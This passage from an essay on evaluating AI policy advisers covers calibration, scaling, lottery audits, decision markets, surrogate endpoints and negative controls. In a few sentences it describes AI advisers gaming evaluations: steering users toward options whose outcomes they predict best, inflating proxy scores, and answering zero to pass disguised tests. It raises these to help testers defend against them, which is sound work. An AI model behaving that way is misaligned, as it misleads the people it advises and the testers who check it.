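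They also warn that a leaderboard can reward gambling. If many questions depend on an election that could go either way, a model that treats one candidate's victory as certain has an even chance of an excellent score. A calibrated model would hedge on every such question and would probably finish behind a model that bet on the right candidate.

Models have been less well calibrated on yes-or-no events than Vivalt's coverage figures might suggest. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), five leading models answered 300 questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events, and all five were overconfident. The average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers ranged from 12 to 40 percentage points, and only one model had a better Brier score than it would have had by always giving the base rate. Longer reasoning made calibration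 worse. Vivalt's better results may be due to newer models, to the subject, or to asking for a range instead of the probability of a single event.

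## Does accuracy on tested questions carry over to untested ones?

An AI system's record on experiments helps someone who asks about an untested policy only if its accuracy carries over to questions that no experiment will answer. The argument that it does has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The adviser is accurate on checkable questions.
2. Uncheckable questions resemble checkable ones in whatever makes them hard for the adviser.
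3. So the adviser is accurate on uncheckable questions too.

There is good evidence that recent models are accurate on checkable questions, at least in economics, but the score depends on which experiments the tester includes. Vivalt found that GPT-5.5 had a mean squared error of 0.023 on the 21 papers released since May 2026 and 0.032 on all 36 released since January. Including the 15 earlier papers raised the error by almost 40%, even though they had passed the same screening.

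The claim that untested questions resemble tested ones is harder to defend. Sharing a subject isn't enough, since an adviser who forecasts every survival rate correctly can still be wrong about the share of patients a drug saves. Researchers can't check the resemblance directly without the missing answers, but they can study how the questions that get tested differ from those that don't.

### Which places and outcomes get tested

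Allcott's *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* analyzes 111 randomized trials of Opower's energy conservation programs, covering 8.6 million American households. Predictions based on detailed data from the first ten sites substantially overstated the program's effect at the next 101. Utilities in environmentalist areas were more likely to adopt the program, and their customers responded more strongly. Utilities also started with the households that used the most energy, so the effect fell as they expanded the program. An adviser could have forecast the first ten results perfectly and still been too optimistic on average when applying the same reasoning elsewhere. Later trials revealed this error, but nobody can run a trial to find out what tutoring would have done in the town that rejected it.

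Researchers who run trials also favor outcomes they can measure soon. The Perry Preschool Project, a small American program for disadvantaged children, is known largely for benefits that appeared in adulthood, including higher earnings and less crime, which test scores at age six could not have shown. A study of Head Start, the national preschool program that Perry helped to inspire, would have overstated its benefits if it had stopped after a year, because the program's modest gains in children's test performance had largely faded by third grade.

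### What changes when a program grows

Perry and Head Start also differ in size, and the economist John List (2026) compares them on that basis in *The Economics of Scaling Early Childhood Programs*. Perry's estimated benefits are roughly 7 to 10 times its cost, while Head Start serves nearly a million children a year with less impressive results. List gives several reasons why effects shrink as programs grow. Some pilots succeed by chance. Families who volunteer for a pilot tend to be more organized than families in a national program. Pilots can hire teachers with master's degrees and have one adult for every four children, but the supply of such teachers is limited. Attendance was about 85% at Perry and is closer to 65% at Head Start.

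Such losses compound. In List's model, where children's skills build on earlier skills, a 30% drop in quality makes the pilot overstate the full-scale effect by a factor of 1/0.7^1.7, or about 1.8 (List gives 2.1). The inputs are assumptions, so the result illustrates how losses compound but doesn't measure their actual size.

An AI system may also repeat List's headline figure of 50 to 90%, which is given in one passage as the share of results that weaken at scale and in another as how much they weaken. These claims are very different, because a program can lose some of its effect and still keep most of it. ANU's *Making evidence scalable from the start can prevent policy ‘voltage drops’* gives the figure as the share of programs that weaken.

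Part of the apparent loss between Perry and Head Start may come from a change in what children would have done without the program, rather than from scale. List notes research in which Head Start's effect on test scores was much larger when the alternative was no preschool than when it was another preschool.

According to the World Bank's *Implementing successful small interventions at a large scale is hard*, test scores in Kenya rose significantly when an international charity hired extra teachers on fixed-term contracts. When the government offered identical contracts, they had no effect, partly because teachers' unions resisted. In Bangladesh, small grants and interest-free loans helped farm workers migrate to cities during the hungry season, and their incomes rose. In 2017, a charity expanded the program to more than 150,000 households and relaxed the eligibility rules. The larger program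 did not increase migration, and the charity closed it.

The World Bank also cites a review of more than 600 papers, which found smaller effects in larger studies and in government-run programs. Scale may not explain the difference between small and large studies, since a small study has to find a large effect to reach statistical significance, and journals prefer significant results. The Kenyan result is harder to dismiss because the contracts were identical.

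Even a perfectly run program can lose its effect when everyone gets it. Suppose a town has 1,000 job seekers and 400 vacancies, and a trial trains 50 of the job seekers. If 30 of the 50 find work, the other 950 people fill the remaining 370 jobs. Employment is 60% in the trained group and 39% among the rest, so the trial correctly shows a gain of 21 percentage points. If the town then trains all 1,000, there are still only 400 jobs, and employment doesn't change unless employers create more. An AI adviser that forecast 21 points for the trial would be scored as accurate, but the same forecast for the town-wide program would be badly wrong. *Scaling Agricultural Policy Interventions* warns that field experiments may be too small to capture these wider effects, and proposes estimating them with a model of how farms produce and trade, though the estimates then depend on the model's assumptions.

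An AI system may well have read this research and may adjust its answers for scale, but a track record on small trials can't show whether it adjusts them by the right amount. Evaluations of full-scale programs, like those in Kenya and Bangladesh, would be a better test.

### Holding out whole fields

A tester can challenge the claim of resemblance by measuring how calibration changes as questions get less familiar. Suppose she has an AI system's 80% ranges for several hundred trials in education, health, energy and job training. She uses the results from three of the fields to work out how much wider the ranges must be to contain 80% of results, applies that correction to the fourth field, and measures coverage there. She repeats this with each field left out in turn. She can do the same with time, by setting the correction on outcomes measured within a year and testing it on outcomes after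 five, and with size, by moving from charities' pilots to government programs. The results might look like these invented figures:

| Questions used for the test | Coverage of corrected 80% ranges |
|---|---|
| New trials in the same fields | 80% |
| A field left out of the correction | 75% |
| The same, with outcomes after five years | 67% |
| The same, with a government running the program at full scale | 56% |

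With a decline like this, nobody should expect 80% coverage on a question about a national lockdown, which is further from the trials than any row of the table. If coverage stayed near 80% in every row, the claim of resemblance would be much more believable, although the tester would still have to extend the pattern beyond the last row.

With a language model, the tester can leave a field out of the correction but can't remove it from what the model has already learned. The test therefore shows whether a known error rate carries over to a new field, but it shows little about how well the model would perform on a subject that nobody has studied. The test also needs a lot of data. Vivalt's 36 papers, even taken together, were too few to distinguish 75% coverage from 80%, and dividing them among four fields would leave about nine in each.

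Some evidence suggests that calibration doesn't carry over well to different questions. In the Center for Open Science's contest, automated forecasts of replication became less well calibrated when the contest switched to claims about health behavior. Human forecasters' errors about borders and nuclear weapons grew with the time horizon. Leading models in 2025 were overconfident about questions from a prediction market, while most of Vivalt's models had roughly the right coverage for experiments. The last two tests used different models and different kinds of answer, so subject matter may not explain the difference in their results.

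### Auditing by lottery

Testing on held-out fields still depends on which trials people chose to run, a problem that a random audit avoids. Suppose a government lists 2,000 questions about possible programs, and an AI system gives an 80% range for the result of a trial on each one. The government then picks 100 of the questions by lottery, runs those trials and scores the ranges against the results. The system has to answer every question before the lottery, so it can't take more care over the ones that will be tested.

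Suppose that 65 of the 100 ranges contain the result. Coverage over the whole list is then probably between 55% and 74% (a 95% interval). If true coverage were 80%, a result of 65 or fewer would occur in about one in 3,000 audits, so the adviser is overconfident. If its errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, its ranges need to be about 37% wider to reach 80% coverage, though the figure could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 70%.

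The government can apply this finding to the 1,900 questions it didn't audit without arguing that they resemble the 100 it did. Every question was equally likely to be selected, so the two groups differ only by chance.

Questions needn't have equal chances of being drawn in the lottery, as long as the government knows each one's chance. It might give questions with cheap trials a 10% chance and those with expensive trials a 1% chance, then count each result from a cheap trial 10 times and each result from an expensive one 100 times, so that the results represent the whole list. Vivalt suggests focusing research where the models' forecasts are most uncertain and where an answer could change a decision. A lottery could give those questions a higher chance and weight their results in the same way.

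Weighting each tested question by one divided by its chance of selection cannot correct for questions that had no chance of selection, because their weight would be one divided by zero. Suppose 400 of 2,000 questions concern national lockdowns, treatments that doctors won't withhold and other things that nobody can test in a trial. Random selection can then draw only from the other 1,600. If the AI's ranges contain the true answer for 65% of those, coverage on the full list could be anywhere from 52%, if every range for the 400 is wrong, to 72%, if every one is right. Coverage for the 400 alone could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Auditing all 1,600 would remove the sampling error but would not narrow the bounds for the 400.

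Audits are also slow. A trial may take several years to produce results, and by then the developer will probably have replaced the model that made the forecasts.

### Why paired forecasts mislead

It might seem possible to avoid trials by forecasting deaths with and without a mask mandate and subtracting one from the other. Because governments are likelier to impose mandates when deaths are high, the difference can be badly wrong. Suppose that a severe wave and a mild one are equally likely:

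| | Severe wave | Mild wave |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths with a mandate | 80,000 | 16,000 |
| Deaths without a mandate | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Chance that the government imposes one | 90% | 10% |

The mandate prevents a fifth of deaths in either wave, or 12,000 on average. But a forecaster who learns only that there is a mandate should think a severe wave 90% likely and expect 0.9 × 80,000 + 0.1 × 16,000 = 73,600 deaths. Without a mandate, the right forecast is 0.1 × 100,000 + 0.9 × 20,000 = 28,000. Both forecasts are the best possible, but subtracting one from the other makes a policy that saves lives appear to cause 45,600 deaths. *Mantic Monday 11/15* points out that this is the familiar problem of comparing places with and without a policy, applied to forecasts.

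Karger and colleagues avoid this problem by asking forecasters to assume that the policy takes effect immediately and that everything else stays the same. In this example, the forecasts are 48,000 deaths with a mandate and 60,000 without, which gives the correct difference of 12,000. The baseline question needs equally careful wording, because a forecast of deaths in the world as it stands already allows for the government imposing a mandate anyway. That forecast is 50,800 deaths, and compared with it, an immediate mandate prevents only 2,800.

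Someone who asks an AI system what will happen "if the government mandates masks" could get either a forecast of what will follow a mandate or an estimate of what the mandate itself will cause. To ask about cause and effect, the question should specify that everything else stays the same. The answer then can't be checked, so Karger and colleagues score forecasters against one another.

### Markets that sometimes act at random

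Decision markets have the same problem. They are prediction markets that estimate the result of each option open to a decision-maker, and bettors get their money back on any option not taken. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, traces the idea to his 1999 article and calls government by such markets "futarchy". The markets are attractive because bettors have a reason to be accurate and the price combines what they know. Open Philanthropy (2014) reported that Hanson wanted to begin with markets that estimate a large company's share price if its chief executive leaves within the next quarter and if the chief executive stays. The decision would be clear and its consequences visible fairly soon.

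Chen, Kash and colleagues show in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* how the refunds can reward dishonesty. A manager wants to hire whichever of two developers is likelier to finish a project on time. The market gives A a 60% chance and B an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. If she says so, the manager still hires B, nobody scores the forecast for A, and she earns nothing. If she raises A's price to 70% but pushes B's below that, the manager hires A, the worse developer, and the expert profits from having improved A's forecast.

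They propose giving every option some chance of being chosen and dividing each score by that chance. If the manager hires the favorite 95% of the time and the other candidate 5% of the time, scores for the favorite are multiplied by about 1.05 and scores for the other by 20. On average, an expert then earns the same for a good forecast about either candidate, so she gains nothing by influencing the choice. Chen and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can guarantee this if any option has no chance of being chosen. The guarantee covers one forecast at a time, from experts who have no personal stake in the decision.

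The drawback is that the manager must sometimes hire the developer who looks worse. Making this rarer increases the possible payouts, because scores for an option with a one in a thousand chance of being picked are multiplied by 1,000. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) objects to both problems and proposes asking experts to forecast an observable proxy instead, so that their scores no longer depend on which option the manager picks.

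Hanson thinks ordinary decision markets can mostly manage without such lotteries. In his account, prices mislead only when information that arrives after people have bet influences the decision. His remedies are to let decision-makers trade, to announce the time of the decision in advance, or to let market prices determine the decision. In *Decision Selection Bias* he also proposes, as a safeguard, randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that the market would have accepted, since skipping a good change usually does less harm than making a bad one. He accepts that the estimates for adopting a change could still be biased.

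The blogger Dynomight replies in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that letting the market decide doesn't solve the problem. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it is heads. The organizer will flip whichever coin has the higher price and pay $1 for heads. A is the better bet on present knowledge, but traders should pay more for B. If someone discovers that B always lands tails, its price will collapse, A will be flipped instead, and B's buyers will get their money back, so their bets mostly stand only when B lands heads. Another blogger ran a version of this with real traders and revealed which way B lands a day before closing. Until then, the traders bid B far above A. Dynomight concedes that prices were right by the close. Hanson answers that in such examples information arrives between the bets and the decision, which he warns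 against, and that real markets can avoid this. When the timing is uncertain, he suggests a series of markets that each include the option to wait.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that bias can arise even when no outside information is revealed. Its example is a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square. If traders believe that a market would approve the statue only in good times, approval becomes a sign of good times, and bets on approval become worth more. Suppose a welfare index is 100 in good times and 50 in bad, the two are equally likely, and the bull lowers the index by 1. The market approves the bull in 90% of good times and 10% of bad ones.

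| Way of deciding and scoring | Average index if approved | Average index if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Market always decides | 94 | 55 |
| A coin flip decides 5% of cases | 93 | 56 |
| The same, with scores divided by each option's chance | 74 | 75 |

The critique is right that deciding 5% of cases by coin flip hardly helps on its own. But Chen and colleagues also require dividing each score by the probability of the decision that was made. The rare cases where the coin overrules the market then count 40 times over, and the scores reflect the bull's true loss of 1 point. The critique's broader claim, that no payment scheme can both reveal causal effects and let people act on them, is therefore too strong for traders who care only about their scores.

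The argument is more persuasive for traders who want a particular decision. Suppose that bets count only in the 1% of cases decided by a coin flip, and that officials otherwise follow the higher price 80% of the time. A contractor who inflates the price of its own bid wins the contract in about 79% of cases and could lose its bets in only 0.5%. It could stake nearly 160 times the contract's value and still break even. Honest traders would seldom collect for betting against it, although they could use the same money in many such markets at once.

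A developer who trained an AI adviser only on scores from adopted options could teach it to steer people toward the options whose outcomes it predicts most accurately. Giving every option a real chance of being chosen by lottery would remove that incentive. A town council might accept a 5% chance of having to run a tutoring program it thinks inferior, but few governments would let a lottery overrule their decision on a lockdown. A lottery also can't be applied to past decisions, such as those made in March 2020.

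## When can a substitute measure stand in for the truth?

A tester who can't observe what would have happened without a policy can still score an AI system on something else, such as how lifelike its simulated survey answers are or how consistently it answers reworded questions. These are proxies, measurable quantities used in place of the one that matters. Medical researchers have relied on proxies for decades and have worked out how to test them.

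### Drugs that fixed the heartbeat

Drug trials often measure a surrogate endpoint, a substitute for directly measuring how a patient feels, functions or survives (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*). Researchers use blood pressure in place of strokes, for example, or tumor shrinkage in place of survival. A trial can measure blood pressure after two months, whereas counting strokes takes far longer and requires many more patients. Between 17% and 78% of trials use a surrogate as their main outcome, depending on the disease and the definition.

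The best-known failure of a substitute measure came in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so it seemed reasonable to expect that drugs suppressing the extra beats would save lives. CAST enrolled patients with at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. Doctors first tried the drugs on each patient, then randomized only the 1,727 whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 7.7% of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died within an average of 10 months, compared with 3.0% of the 725 on matching placebos. The investigators stopped using both drugs.

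The drugs had improved the heartbeat of every patient in the comparison, so the proxy did not predict the deaths. The result applies to these drugs and these patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors later extended it to other heart conditions without direct evidence.

### Why correlation between patients is not enough

Suppose half of heart attack survivors have badly damaged hearts, many extra beats and a 10% risk of death within a year. The other half have lightly damaged hearts, no extra beats and a 2% risk. Extra beats then predict death very well, since patients who have them die at five times the rate of those who don't. A new drug stops the extra beats but doesn't repair the damage. Its side effects add 3 percentage points to everyone's risk, so the overall death rate rises from 6% to 9% even though the extra beats are gone.

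An AI system's longer answers may be more accurate than its shorter ones because it has more to say about well-studied subjects. Telling it to write at length about every subject would not make its answers more accurate.

In 1989, the year of the CAST report, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter standard. As *Informed decision‐making* quotes him, a surrogate should "yield unambiguous information about differential treatment effects on the true endpoint". Researchers usually check this through four conditions, which *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* lists:

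- The treatment improves the true outcome.
- The treatment improves the proxy.
- The proxy and the true outcome are correlated.
- After adjustment for the proxy, the treatment has no significant effect on the true outcome.

The last condition is the demanding one. It requires that, once we know a patient's proxy, knowing whether the patient was treated tells us nothing more about the risk:

P(death | proxy, treatment) = P(death | proxy)

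The invented heart drug fails. Among patients with no extra beats, 2% of the untreated die but 9% of the treated do.

This condition is hard to confirm in a single trial, because an effect that is not statistically significant may still be too large to ignore. Even a proxy that meets all four conditions may have no influence on the outcome. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that the conditions do not account for hidden causes that the proxy and the outcome share. Suppose that half of patients are robust, with a normal blood reading and a 4% risk of death, and half are frail, with an abnormal reading and a 20% risk. A drug makes every reading normal and, through an unrelated mechanism, lowers the risk of death to 2% for the robust and 6% for the frail. The overall death rate falls from 12% to 4%. Among patients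 with normal readings, 4% die with the drug and 4% without it, so the change in the reading appears to explain the whole benefit, even though it contributed nothing. A drug that only normalized the reading would do just as well on the proxy but prevent no deaths.

### Comparing effects across trials

Later researchers therefore looked at many trials together. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* describes the aim, which is for the effect on the proxy to predict the effect on the true outcome. For each trial, a researcher works out both effects and then checks whether they rise and fall together. Here are two proxies in four invented trials:

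| Trial | Improvement in proxy A | Improvement in proxy B | Deaths prevented per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 16 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 19 |

Both proxies might be strongly correlated with survival among patients within each trial, but only A is useful for judging a new drug. If the drug improves A by 5 points, a straight line through these results predicts that it will prevent about 12 deaths per 1,000. The prediction could still be wrong if the new drug works differently from the four old ones, and in practice four trials would be too few.

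In AI advice, a single answer corresponds to a patient, and a change to the system, such as a new prompt or more training, corresponds to a treatment. A proxy that identifies one system's better answers may be useless for choosing between prompts. To find out whether it helps with that choice, a tester has to try many changes and measure how each one affects both the proxy and the accuracy of the advice.

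### Lifelike answers, wrong effects

Researchers who use language models to simulate survey experiments usually defend the method by showing that the simulated answers resemble those of real people. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) tested whether this resemblance, which they call statistical realism, is a good proxy for accurate estimates of treatment effects.

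Li and Ji used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received either one of 11 interventions on climate change or none. One intervention described the scientific consensus, and another asked people to write a letter to a future generation. The experiment measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and how many trees people earned through a task that funds planting. Li and Ji gave three small, older models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) a profile of each participant, including age, country, possessions and politics, and the text of any intervention the person received. The models predicted each person's answers, and Li and Ji compared these predictions with those of two standard regression methods. All figures are on a scale of 0 to 100.

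| Average error | Language models | Regressions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a person's answers | 24.3 to 26.1 | 23.0 and 23.7 | 1.07 |
| In an intervention's effect | 8.7 to 9.4 | 4.3 to 4.4 | 2.10 |

The models were almost as realistic as the regressions but made errors about effects that were twice as large. The regressions had an advantage because Li and Ji fitted them to real answers from people who had received each intervention. Such a regression needs those answers, so it could not forecast the effects of an untested policy.

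A more realistic simulation can estimate an effect less accurately, because an effect is a difference between two averages. Suppose real people average 60 without a message and 63 with it. A simulation that gives 50 and 53 is 10 points too low both times, so the errors cancel and its estimate of the effect, 3 points, is right. A simulation that gives 62 and 61 is only 2 points off each time, but it wrongly implies that the message lowers the average.

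Realism was no better as a guide to which countries' estimates to trust. Across countries, the correlation between the two kinds of error was only 0.10. Only three countries were in both the ten where GPT's answers were most realistic and the ten where its estimated effects were most accurate. Noise probably explains part of this. Splitting 59,508 people among 62 countries and 12 groups leaves about 80 people per group in each country, so the measured effects are imprecise, which would weaken any correlation.

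Li and Ji compared prompts using only people who had received no intervention, as someone without a trial would have to do. A prompt that included six real answers from similar people had the lowest error in predicting people's answers for all three models, but it made the estimated effects worse in 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome. Claude's error in the estimated effect on tree planting rose from 8.4 points to 44.2. The estimates got worse even though, in the full test, the six answers came from people in the same experimental group, which is information no forecaster would have.

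Another prompt told the models to reason from a person's values to their beliefs and then to their actions. It improved the estimates of effects in 8 of 9 combinations, but its results on realism were mixed. A tester who chose the prompt with the most realistic results would have passed over the one that gave better advice.

Li and Ji traced part of the problem to how the models linked attitudes to behavior. Belief in climate change had a correlation of only 0.11 with tree planting among real participants, but 0.39 in GPT's simulated answers with the ordinary prompt. When Li and Ji rewrote messages to argue the opposite case, GPT's estimates for attitudes generally moved in the expected direction, but its estimates for behavior showed no consistent pattern. Fixing the link would not have been enough, because the prompt that asked for reasoning from values produced the best estimates of effects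 even though it raised the correlation to 0.75.

Two more climate experiments, in 12 and 27 countries, also showed no consistent relationship between realism and accuracy, so realism isn't a reliable way to tell whether a simulation has worked. All three experiments concern climate change, though, and larger or newer models may behave differently. Simulation can work. In the *Nature* study by Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, GPT-4's simulated effects correlated strongly with real ones.

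### How good is 75%?

A high score on a proxy can also mean very little by itself. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested "digital twins", language models that imitate a particular person after reading that person's answers to 500 questions. They ran 19 studies on both the people and their twins, which used GPT-4.1. Accuracy was 100% minus the average gap between a twin's answer and its human's, as a percentage of the answer scale. The twins scored 75%, which looks good given that people who repeated an earlier set of questions matched their own answers with 82% accuracy.

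But random answers scored 63%. Twins built from 14 demographic facts, such as age and income, did about as well as those built from the full 500 answers.

The extra detail looked worthwhile on another measure. Peng and colleagues also calculated how well the twins captured differences between people, and found an average correlation of about 0.2 for the full twins and less for the demographic ones. On one question about feeling a lack of control, the full profile raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 89.2% to 90.7%. A developer could claim that personal detail matters a great deal or hardly at all, depending on which measure they used.

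Neither measure shows whether twins respond to a treatment as people do. Peng and colleagues note that in an earlier test, twins built from the same data were 72% accurate but reproduced only about half of the experimental effects tested.

### Questions with known answers

A tester can ask about effects whose size is already known instead of relying on a proxy. Epidemiologists do this with negative controls, which pair a treatment with an outcome that has no causal link to it. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* gives the example of flu vaccination and injuries. A flu vaccine can't plausibly prevent injuries, so if a study finds fewer injuries among vaccinated people, those people probably differed from the rest in other ways. The study's estimate of the vaccine's effect on flu is then suspect too.

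Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2013), in *Interpreting observational studies*, rebuilt three published studies of drug side effects and applied the same methods to comparison drugs that were not believed to cause the side effect. About 5% of the comparison drugs should have shown a statistically significant link by chance. The actual share was 50% with one method and 72% with each of the other two. One of these methods linked the antidepressant sertraline to bleeding in the upper digestive tract, with an odds ratio of 2.2, but many of the comparison drugs had odds ratios as high or higher.

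Testing whether a method detects real effects takes positive controls, drug-outcome pairs whose effect is known and not zero. Negative controls can't show this. Positive controls are scarce, and doctors who know about a side effect try to prevent it, which distorts the records. Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues (2018) made their own in *Empirical confidence interval calibration for population-level effect estimation studies*. They took two blood thinners, neither of which causes ingrown nails, and added simulated cases among users of one drug until the risk was 1.5, 2 or 4 times as high. They gave more of the extra cases to patients who, based on their records, seemed more likely to get ingrown nails, so that known differences between the groups would still distort the comparison.

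They then used the errors on all these controls to correct the estimates that mattered, much as one corrects a scale by weighing objects of known weight. The method is called empirical calibration. In its simplest form, the tester finds the average bias on the controls, μ, and how much the bias varies from one control to another, σ. For a new estimate y with standard error τ, the corrected estimate and its standard error are

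y − μ and √(σ² + τ²)

Ratios such as relative risks must first be converted to logarithms. On that scale, one of the methods, a case-control design, had an average bias of about 0.32, with a standard deviation of about 0.18. Suppose it finds that a drug doubles a risk, with a standard error of 0.07 on the log scale. The usual 95% range is 1.74 to 2.29. After correction for the average bias and its variation, the estimate is 1.45 and the range is 0.99 to 2.14, so the drug may have no effect. A larger database would shrink the standard error but not the standard deviation of the bias.

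This table shows the coverage of 95% ranges on about 50 negative controls for each method.

| Method | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Blood thinners, no adjustment for differences between patients | 47% | 98% |
| Blood thinners, matched patients | 88% | 94% |
| Antidepressants, patients with bleeding compared with others | 30% | 96% |
| Antidepressants, each patient compared at different times | 60% | 92% |

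Coverage also stayed close to 95% when Schuemie and colleagues corrected each control using only the others.

The method assumes that the bias in the question of interest comes from the same distribution as the biases in the controls, and nobody can verify that. Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving reproducibility by using high-throughput observational studies with empirical calibration*, found a case where this assumption probably failed. They compared 17 treatments for depression, using 52 negative controls, and their results agreed with four of five findings from randomized trials. The exception was bupropion. In trials, it causes less sexual dysfunction than several other antidepressants, but in one database the calibrated estimate was a 43% higher risk of reduced libido than with sertraline (95% range 9% to 89%). Guidelines suggest bupropion for patients who have sexual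 side effects on other drugs, so many who took it may already have had the problem. A control such as ingrown nails wouldn't share that bias.

In *Negative controls and how to use them*, Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls. Only 4.3% of those papers explained why the controls should share the bias of the main question. Bots and colleagues add that calibration makes real effects easier to miss. In *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases*, 10 of 22 negative controls were significant before calibration. After calibration, none of the controls was significant, but neither was any of the eight skin diseases under study. The calibration may have removed false findings, true ones or both.

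### Asking an AI in disguise

Schuemie and colleagues designed these methods for medical databases, but a tester could adapt them for an AI adviser. The control questions have to look like the real ones. Asking whether a blood thinner causes ingrown nails would be pointless, because the AI would already have the answer.

Suppose a town ran a single tutoring program under two names, K and M, and keener families mostly signed up for K. The tester gives an AI the pupils' records and asks how much more K raised test scores than M. The true answer is zero, but K's pupils have higher scores, so an AI that mistakes the families' keenness for an effect of the program will give a positive number. Shuffling the labels at random would also make the true effect zero, but it would remove the difference in keenness and make the question too easy. The tester adds a known amount to the scores of K's pupils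 to create a positive control.

The AI's errors on many such questions can then correct its other answers. Say that it gives an average estimate of 0.05 SD when the true effect is zero, and that its estimates vary around this with an SD of 0.08. If it then estimates 0.20 SD for a real program, the negative controls alone suggest an answer of 0.15. But suppose positive controls show that the AI also understates real effects, so that on average

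AI's estimate = 0.05 + 0.6 × true effect

The corrected answer is then (0.20 − 0.05)/0.6 = 0.25, with an 80% range of about 0.08 to 0.42. Using only negative controls would have moved the estimate in the wrong direction and given a perfect score to an adviser that claims that nothing ever works.

Controls for questions about one person are harder to find. A drug with an average effect of zero can't serve as a negative control, because it may save some patients and kill as many others. A case where the treatment came too late can. If a patient's fever ended on day 8 and the antibiotic began on day 10, the drug didn't end the fever, and the tester can include those dates in a long medical file without pointing them out to the AI. For a positive control, the file could describe a patient who was revived with a defibrillator after their heart stopped. These cases expose gross errors but reveal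 little about whether 20% or 55% is the better answer for a patient like the father who took dexamethasone.

The disguise must not change the right answer. A tester might take the file of a survivor who received a placebo and tell the AI that the patient took dexamethasone. The drug can't have saved that patient, but an adviser who believes the file should still put the chance that it did between 17% and 59%, and would lose marks for doing so. Controls should also be a minority of the questions, because otherwise an AI that suspects a test can do well by answering zero every time.

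### Validating a proxy for trustworthiness

Known-answer questions can also show whether an easier-to-measure proxy is worth using. Relying on a proxy is riskiest when a developer uses it to choose or train the adviser. Suppose a developer tests 100 versions of a system and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, which will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above average. If the proxy's correlation with accuracy is 0.3 and both follow bell curves, the chosen version's accuracy will on average be only about 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75 standard deviations above the mean. Training on the proxy is riskier because it can raise the score without improving accuracy, just as the heart drug encainide suppressed extra heartbeats without protecting the patient. A correlation measured before training is then no longer reliable.

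A tester could validate a proxy as follows:

1. Decide what the proxy is supposed to predict. For policy advice, this is the error in estimated effects and the coverage of the ranges, rather than how lifelike or well argued the answers are.
2. Collect checkable questions that the adviser can't have seen, from several fields, and mix in disguised negative and positive controls. Set some aside for the last step.
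3. Score many versions of the adviser, with different models, prompts and training, on both the proxy and the questions. Include trivial advisers, such as one that answers at random and one that always answers zero.
4. Check whether changes that improve the proxy also reduce the errors, as in the comparison across drug trials. Test the relationship on versions and fields that played no part in finding it, and report attitudes, behavior and other kinds of outcome separately.
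5. Use the proxy to select or train an adviser, then measure its errors again on the questions set aside. Stop using the proxy if it has improved but the errors have not. Repeat this check with new questions after every further round of selection or training.

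## What can simulated worlds show?

In a computer simulation, a tester can save the state of the world, change one thing and run history again from the same point. The second run provides the outcome that is missing in the father's case, so the tester can score an adviser on the counterfactual instead of a proxy. The tester can also create a new world for each test, so its history can't be in a model's training data.

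Most simulations involve chance, so one rerun isn't enough. Suppose an empire in a strategy game survives in 40% of reruns, or in 50% if it starts with more gold. If luck in the two kinds of run is independent, a single pair of runs will make the gold appear to save the empire 30% of the time (0.5 × 0.6) and to destroy it 20% of the time (0.5 × 0.4). A thousand runs of each kind would show an average effect of 10 percentage points, give or take about 4. As with the drug trials, the survival rates alone don't determine how often the gold saves the empire. It could be anywhere from 10% to 50% of the time, depending on how the programmer links the luck in one run to the luck in the other.

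### Forecasters in invented worlds

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, used simulations in this way in a program called FOCUS. Analysts who review an intelligence failure often conclude that a different method would have prevented it, and that conclusion becomes a lesson for the future. According to IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, there had been little research on whether such claims are accurate. The program's goal was to find procedures that make these claims more accurate.

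Quartz's *How individuals and companies can get better at making decisions* (2020) describes the first round. Four teams answered questions about four simulations, including the strategy game Civilization V and an epidemic called PurplePox. In one Civilization game, the Inca were the strongest empire by turn 500. Forecasters received a 57-page report on the game and had to estimate how the Inca would have done if the river around their capital had dried up at the start. They could also study 50 other games. For PurplePox, they saw data from one county of a fictional island and had to predict what would have happened across the island if schools had closed early.

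| Team | Members | Accuracy compared with the students |
|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment | Superforecasters | 0.60 SD better |
| Raytheon BBN | Members of the public who passed tests of intelligence and personality | 0.37 SD better |
| Charles River Analytics | | About the same |
| Mercyhurst University | Students of intelligence analysis | |

The teams differed in both their members and their methods, so we can't tell from these results which mattered more. Expertise in the subject didn't guarantee success. The epidemiologists who advised the superforecasters on PurplePox also made their own predictions, which one of the researchers described as "way off".

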